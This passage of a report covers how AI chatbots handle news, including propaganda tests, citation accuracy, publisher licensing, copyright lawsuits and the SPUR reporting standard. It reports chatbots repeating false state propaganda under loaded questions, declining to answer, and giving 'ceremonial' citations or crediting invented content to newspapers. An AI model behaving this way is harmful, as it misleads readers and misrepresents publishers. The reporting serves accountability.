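The comparison with search engines that the 2025 study lacked came in August 2026, for one kind of question. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster, which had taken part in the EBU and BBC study, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other assumed that the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" (Russia had shelled it.)

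Six chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed completely less often than search engines. A chatbot failed completely if it never challenged the false story. A search engine failed completely only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story, which was a generous test because one sound link was enough to pass. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

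The test was small and in English only, and Google objected that such questions are rare. Its result fits with a separate NewsGuard audit, in which ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time. Lin and Blachez (2026) reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

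In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied, The Insider reported. They gave full summaries with links and quotes, sometimes after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

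RSF's test shows a limit of attribution, since an assistant can quote a propaganda outlet faithfully and link to it correctly. The test doesn't measure how often people come across this material by accident, because RSF asked for it. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found Russian state-attributed sources in nearly 18% of 300 chatbot answers, though some of its prompts were deliberately biased.

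### Do people follow the links?

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to survey results in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). The true share could be lower, because people may overstate how carefully they check.

A few days later, Reeves (2026) argued in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that publishers play a crucial part in making AI answers plausible. Both were comment articles in Press Gazette, a British trade publication that campaigns for quality news media, and their message suits publishers who want payment or credit.

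A bad citation can do more harm than none if people trust an answer because it names a newspaper but don't open the link. Yle's journalists found many "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, NPR reported. Most of those claims had no citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

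Journalists in the EBU and BBC study sometimes needed several hours to check a single answer, so even a careful user would struggle to check everything. Uncorrected errors may also harm newsrooms. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained mistakes.

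## How have AI companies responded?

A search of public sources found no AI company that has endorsed the five principles or entered the formal dialogue they propose. The companies have said little about the BBC and EBU studies. They pay some publishers for news, but in US courts they defend training on content they have not paid for. By early October 2026, they had not committed to a new publishers' standard for reporting how AI uses news.

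### Replies to the principles

Some companies may be talking to the associations in private, so the lack of a public record doesn't prove that every company has refused. A secret endorsement is unlikely, though, because the campaign would have a strong reason to announce it.

The campaign's leaders kept inviting AI companies to collaborate even as the wording of the principles became firmer. Corbin said in remarks published by InPublishing that the campaign was "not about finger-pointing", and Peyrègne called it "an invitation to collaborate" in the appeal that FIPP published.

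AI companies have a legal reason not to endorse the principles. Several are arguing in court that they can train on news without permission, and opposing lawyers could cite a company's endorsement of the consent principle against it. A company might accept the attribution principle, but the campaign asks for endorsement of all five principles together.

### Comments on the studies

After the BBC's first study in February 2025, OpenAI told BBC News that it helped ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users discover quality content through summaries, quotes, links and attribution. It also said it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. Its response addressed sourcing but not the factual errors the BBC had found.

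The larger study in October drew even less response from the companies. According to press reports, they did not immediately comment, and Reuters relied on their earlier statements. OpenAI and Microsoft had previously said they were trying to solve the problem of hallucinations, or invented details. Google said on its website that it welcomed feedback on Gemini. Perplexity claimed on its website that its Deep Research mode had 93.9% factual accuracy, but the journalists had tested the free default mode, which is faster.

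Two weeks later Corbin said that AI was not yet a reliable source of news and that "the AI industry is not making that a priority". The companies' silence is consistent with this charge but doesn't prove it, because a company can fix errors without discussing them. The BBC's own results had improved somewhat between the two rounds, and newer models do well on simple news questions. But the companies haven't publicly accepted the broadcasters' criteria or set a target for accuracy in news.

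### Licensing deals

AI companies have done more on recognition than on the other principles, at least for the publishers they choose to pay. By October 2026 OpenAI had signed around 20 deals with publishers and faced a similar number of lawsuits, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). The table gives examples from Press Gazette's lists and from the Columbia Journalism Review.

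| Company | Reported arrangement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years for News Corp. In 2024 it was reportedly offering other publishers $1 million to $5 million a year |
| Meta | Up to $50 million a year for News Corp |
| Amazon | Payment by usage for Reach, publisher of the Mirror and Express |
| Perplexity | A $42.5 million pool, which publishers share according to how often its Comet browser and AI agent use their work |
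| Microsoft | A marketplace for publishers' content, with the Associated Press, USA Today Co. and People Inc. as launch partners |
| Google | Deals with The Guardian, The Washington Post, the Financial Times and others, which it describes as extensions of existing partnerships and not as licences |

The deals cover different uses. The New York Times lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its models on the paper's work. Many other deals focus on retrieval, and some also give the publisher access to the AI company's technology.

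An AI company that has signed a deal with a publisher has probably met the first two principles for that publisher. The deals do less for plurality. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signs a handful more. This makes commercial sense, since one big newspaper covers most of a country's major stories, and negotiating with thousands of small publishers would be slow and expensive.

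Danish publishers tried to solve that problem by negotiating together. Their organisation, DPCMO, represents almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, so an AI company could license their news in one contract. DPCMO still has no deal with OpenAI. Karen Rønde, its chief executive, said that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish news but will not pay for it. According to DPCMO, OpenAI also refused to take part in talks with a mediator appointed by the Danish government. DPCMO announced a lawsuit in February 2026.

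That is the publishers' account of the talks, and OpenAI may have thought the price too high or the claim legally weak. Even so, the Danish case is discouraging, because the principles depend on AI companies being willing to deal with news organisations as a group.

### The fair-use dispute in the United States

AI companies mainly argue that they don't need permission because training is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. The copier has a stronger case if the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and doesn't simply replace the original.

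On this view, a developer copies an article, along with millions of other documents, so that a model can learn patterns of language and information and then write new text. Readers don't use the model to read old newspaper articles, and copyright doesn't give newspapers ownership of the facts they report. When the online publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, the company replied that its models "empower innovation" and are trained on publicly available data.

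The New York Times was the first major newspaper to challenge AI companies' use of its work, suing OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The case had not reached trial by October 2026. USA Today Co. sued OpenAI on 8 October 2026, alleging unauthorised use of reporting from 19 publications, including Louisville's Courier Journal (Goodman and Sonka, 2026, *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*). Both publishers license their work to other AI companies, so they object to unpaid use rather than to AI itself.

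The US government has taken OpenAI's side. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the combined OpenAI cases, which include the New York Times lawsuit. It argued that training is highly transformative and should generally count as fair use. It made economic and political arguments too:

- Requiring paid licences would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, as Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, reported.
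- If OpenAI lost, national security could suffer and small publishers could end up worse off than large ones, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times*.

The point about smaller publishers is plausible, since the current deals favour large ones. If training required a licence, developers might pay a few big newspaper groups and leave everyone else out. But small publishers don't get paid under fair use either.

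Publishers can answer the economic argument by pointing to existing licensing deals. If OpenAI can pay News Corp, licensing is possible, and unpaid copying arguably damages the market for it. The companies' best reply is that a few dozen contracts with big publishers don't show that anyone could license millions of websites.

Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Justice Department's view doesn't bind the judge and that its filing took key government agencies by surprise. But some independent commentators agree with its legal argument, including the copyright scholar Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, and Techdirt, in *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026). The Techdirt article supports fair use but denies that this Justice Department has any credibility.

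If OpenAI wins, the consent principle will go further than US law, as it probably already goes further than EU law, which requires publishers to opt out. The result may not settle whether retrieval is legal. Sag notes that the department separated training from any infringing text that a model later produces, so a developer could train a model lawfully and still infringe copyright through the model's answers.

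### Lawsuits over AI answers

The cases against Perplexity centre on retrieval. The New York Times accuses the company of taking paywalled articles and delivering them to its own customers. CNN sued in May 2026 after the two companies failed to agree on a licence. "You can't copyright facts," a Perplexity spokesperson responded. That is correct, but it doesn't address the claim that Perplexity's answers also copy the articles' wording.

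Perplexity has been more conciliatory in other disputes. When Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun sued over 119,467 articles, the company apologised for "the misunderstanding" and said it was committed to ensuring that publishers benefit from AI. It told the owner of the Chicago Tribune that it didn't train models on the group's content and received only factual summaries in certain cases. The Tribune alleges in its lawsuit that Perplexity's answers contain verbatim copies.

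The Tribune also says that Perplexity infringes its trademark by attributing invented content to the newspaper and by leaving out parts of articles without telling the user. Trademark law could be more useful than copyright when an assistant puts a newspaper's name on something the paper never published, which is one of the harms that motivated the attribution principle.

The main dispute with Google is about the AI summaries above its search results. Penske Media, the owner of Variety and Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025. It says it can't keep its work out of the summaries and still appear normally in search. Google replied that the summaries make search more useful and send traffic to a wider range of sites.

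Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that Google search referrals to more than 2,500 publishers' sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. This figure doesn't show how much of the fall AI summaries caused. It also doesn't refute Google, since a wider range of sites could be getting visits while news sites get fewer.

### Meta's new terms

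In October 2026, Meta gave notice of terms that would let it scrape and reuse the content of any publisher using Facebook or Instagram, including content never posted on either platform. Brooker (2026) reported in *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief* that Meta had moved the deadline for accepting the terms or leaving the platforms from 30 October to 20 November after publishers protested.

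Meta also removed the word "train" from the clause. The European Publishers Council, a trade group, argued that the change still let Meta use articles for training and AI answers. The council asked the European Commission to halt the terms before the deadline, according to *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026).

Meta could argue that it gives publishers free access to a huge audience, that a platform may set conditions on that access, and that publishers who dislike the conditions can leave. A few announced that they were quitting the platforms, including the Norwegian local newspaper Fjell-Ljom and McKinley Park News in the United States.

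A publisher that depends on Facebook to reach readers can't easily leave. The terms also cover much more than what publishers post there, which makes them hard to justify as a condition of hosting those posts. And since Meta pays News Corp for similar material, the terms look like a way to get it free from publishers with less bargaining power.

The dispute exposes a weakness in the consent principle, which requires authorisation but does not require it to be freely given. A publisher that accepted Meta's terms to keep its Facebook page would have formally authorised the use.

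Competition authorities and courts can examine that pressure. By early November, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority was investigating whether the terms could "unfairly harm" news publishers. By then, Norwegian media companies had also won an initial victory that required a court to review the terms before they took effect. In July, France's competition authority had ordered Meta to resume good-faith negotiations with French publishers over payment. Since December 2025, Google has faced a similar European Commission inquiry into its use of publishers' content for AI.

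### SPUR's standard

News organisations began working on common standards without waiting for AI companies to join a dialogue. SPUR, a publishers' coalition founded in February 2026, had more than 80 members in over 20 countries by October, including The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and several large EBU members such as the BBC and Radio France. (Press Gazette, which reports on SPUR, is an associate member.) SPUR writes common technical rules for its members but doesn't sell licences, so they make their own deals.

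On 2 October, SPUR published version 1.0 of a standard for how AI companies report to publishers what happens to their articles, images, video and audio. The standard defines five events. The table compares them with the attribution principle, which requires the original source to be "visible and verifiable".

| Event | What happened | What it adds to attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The AI system fetched the article | Nothing for the user, who can't see this step |
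| Grounded | The system put the article into the material from which the model writes | Shows the publisher which answers may rest on its work and should credit it |
| Cited | The answer credited or linked to the article | Records whether the company named the source |
| Displayed | The user saw the reference or some of the content | Records whether the source was visible |
| Engaged | The user clicked, copied or shared | Gives a sign of whether the user opened the source |

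The comparison between grounded and cited articles is the most useful part. Suppose an assistant uses a newspaper's reports in 1,000 answers and cites the newspaper in 600. The newspaper would learn that its work may have gone uncredited in 400 answers. Publishers have no practical way of discovering this now, because they can see bots fetching their pages but not what the software does afterwards.

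The standard falls short of the principle because it sends the information to publishers, while the principle is meant to help the public, and because it doesn't record whether the cited article supports the answer. When ChatGPT used the wrong total for extreme weather events in the EBU and BBC study, a perfect log would have recorded the source as retrieved, grounded and cited, but someone would still have had to read the answer to find the mistake. The standard also doesn't cover training, because its events track only how an article is used in individual answers.

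Publishers would have to trust the reports as well. SPUR planned to discuss auditing at a technical meeting in mid-October, but the standard only measures use. News Machines, a newsletter, concluded that until somebody verifies the numbers, they are a rough guide and not reliable enough to bill from.

As of 5 October 2026, no AI company had committed to adopting SPUR's AI content tracking standard (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*), and no later report of adoption turned up. SPUR had invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, but none had confirmed. Google said it "frequently" engages with SPUR and other associations. The other four didn't respond before the article was published. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, said OpenAI was aware of the standard but hadn't commented on it.

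Microsoft attended a London session on the draft, according to Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?*, and the licensing start-ups TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS plan to use the standard in their products. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also begun to offer their own usage reports. These could help publishers, but each company decides what its reports contain, so publishers may not be able to compare them.

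AI companies have reasons to hesitate. In June, *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content* (Tobitt, 2026) described a draft that asked for every event to be reported in real time to a destination of the publisher's choice. This would take engineering work and give publishers evidence to use in price negotiations. A company can also buy scraped news through outside services more quickly than it can negotiate a licence. Some publishers may not need the data. Le Monde has guaranteed minimum payments from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, so it earns money however often they use its articles.

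### Has the EBU turned to regulation?

The EBU has combined invitations to AI companies with pressure for accountability since at least the start of the FACTS IN : FACTS OUT campaign. After the friendly invitation of May 2025, the EBU pressed EU and national regulators in October 2025 to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. Two weeks later, the campaign invited AI companies to collaborate. In July 2026, at a side event of a UN meeting in Geneva, the EBU demanded "enforceable accountability" from AI companies for how accurately their products report the news, according to Advanced Television.

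The July appeal went further in one respect, because it concerned the design of AI governance frameworks as well as the enforcement of existing laws. But the EBU's formal request was for public service media to be recognized as a trust anchor, which could help its members without binding any AI company. 5Rights, a children's rights group at the same event, made a more specific demand for regulation. It wanted developers to prove that AI systems affecting children are safe and accurate before release.

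Private publishers are also appealing to governments. In October, seven associations from Europe and Canada asked that the EU–Canada summit declaration include a commitment to support independent media. They complained particularly about AI summaries in search. Neither the EBU nor WAN-IFRA was among the seven, and the request contained no draft law.

An enforceable rule on accuracy would be harder to write than one on contracts or payment, because a public body would have to decide whether an answer about the news was right, including on disputed political stories. Publishers would be unlikely to want a government to have that power over their own articles. The competition cases avoid this problem, since the British authority can decide whether Meta's terms are unfair without judging any news reports.
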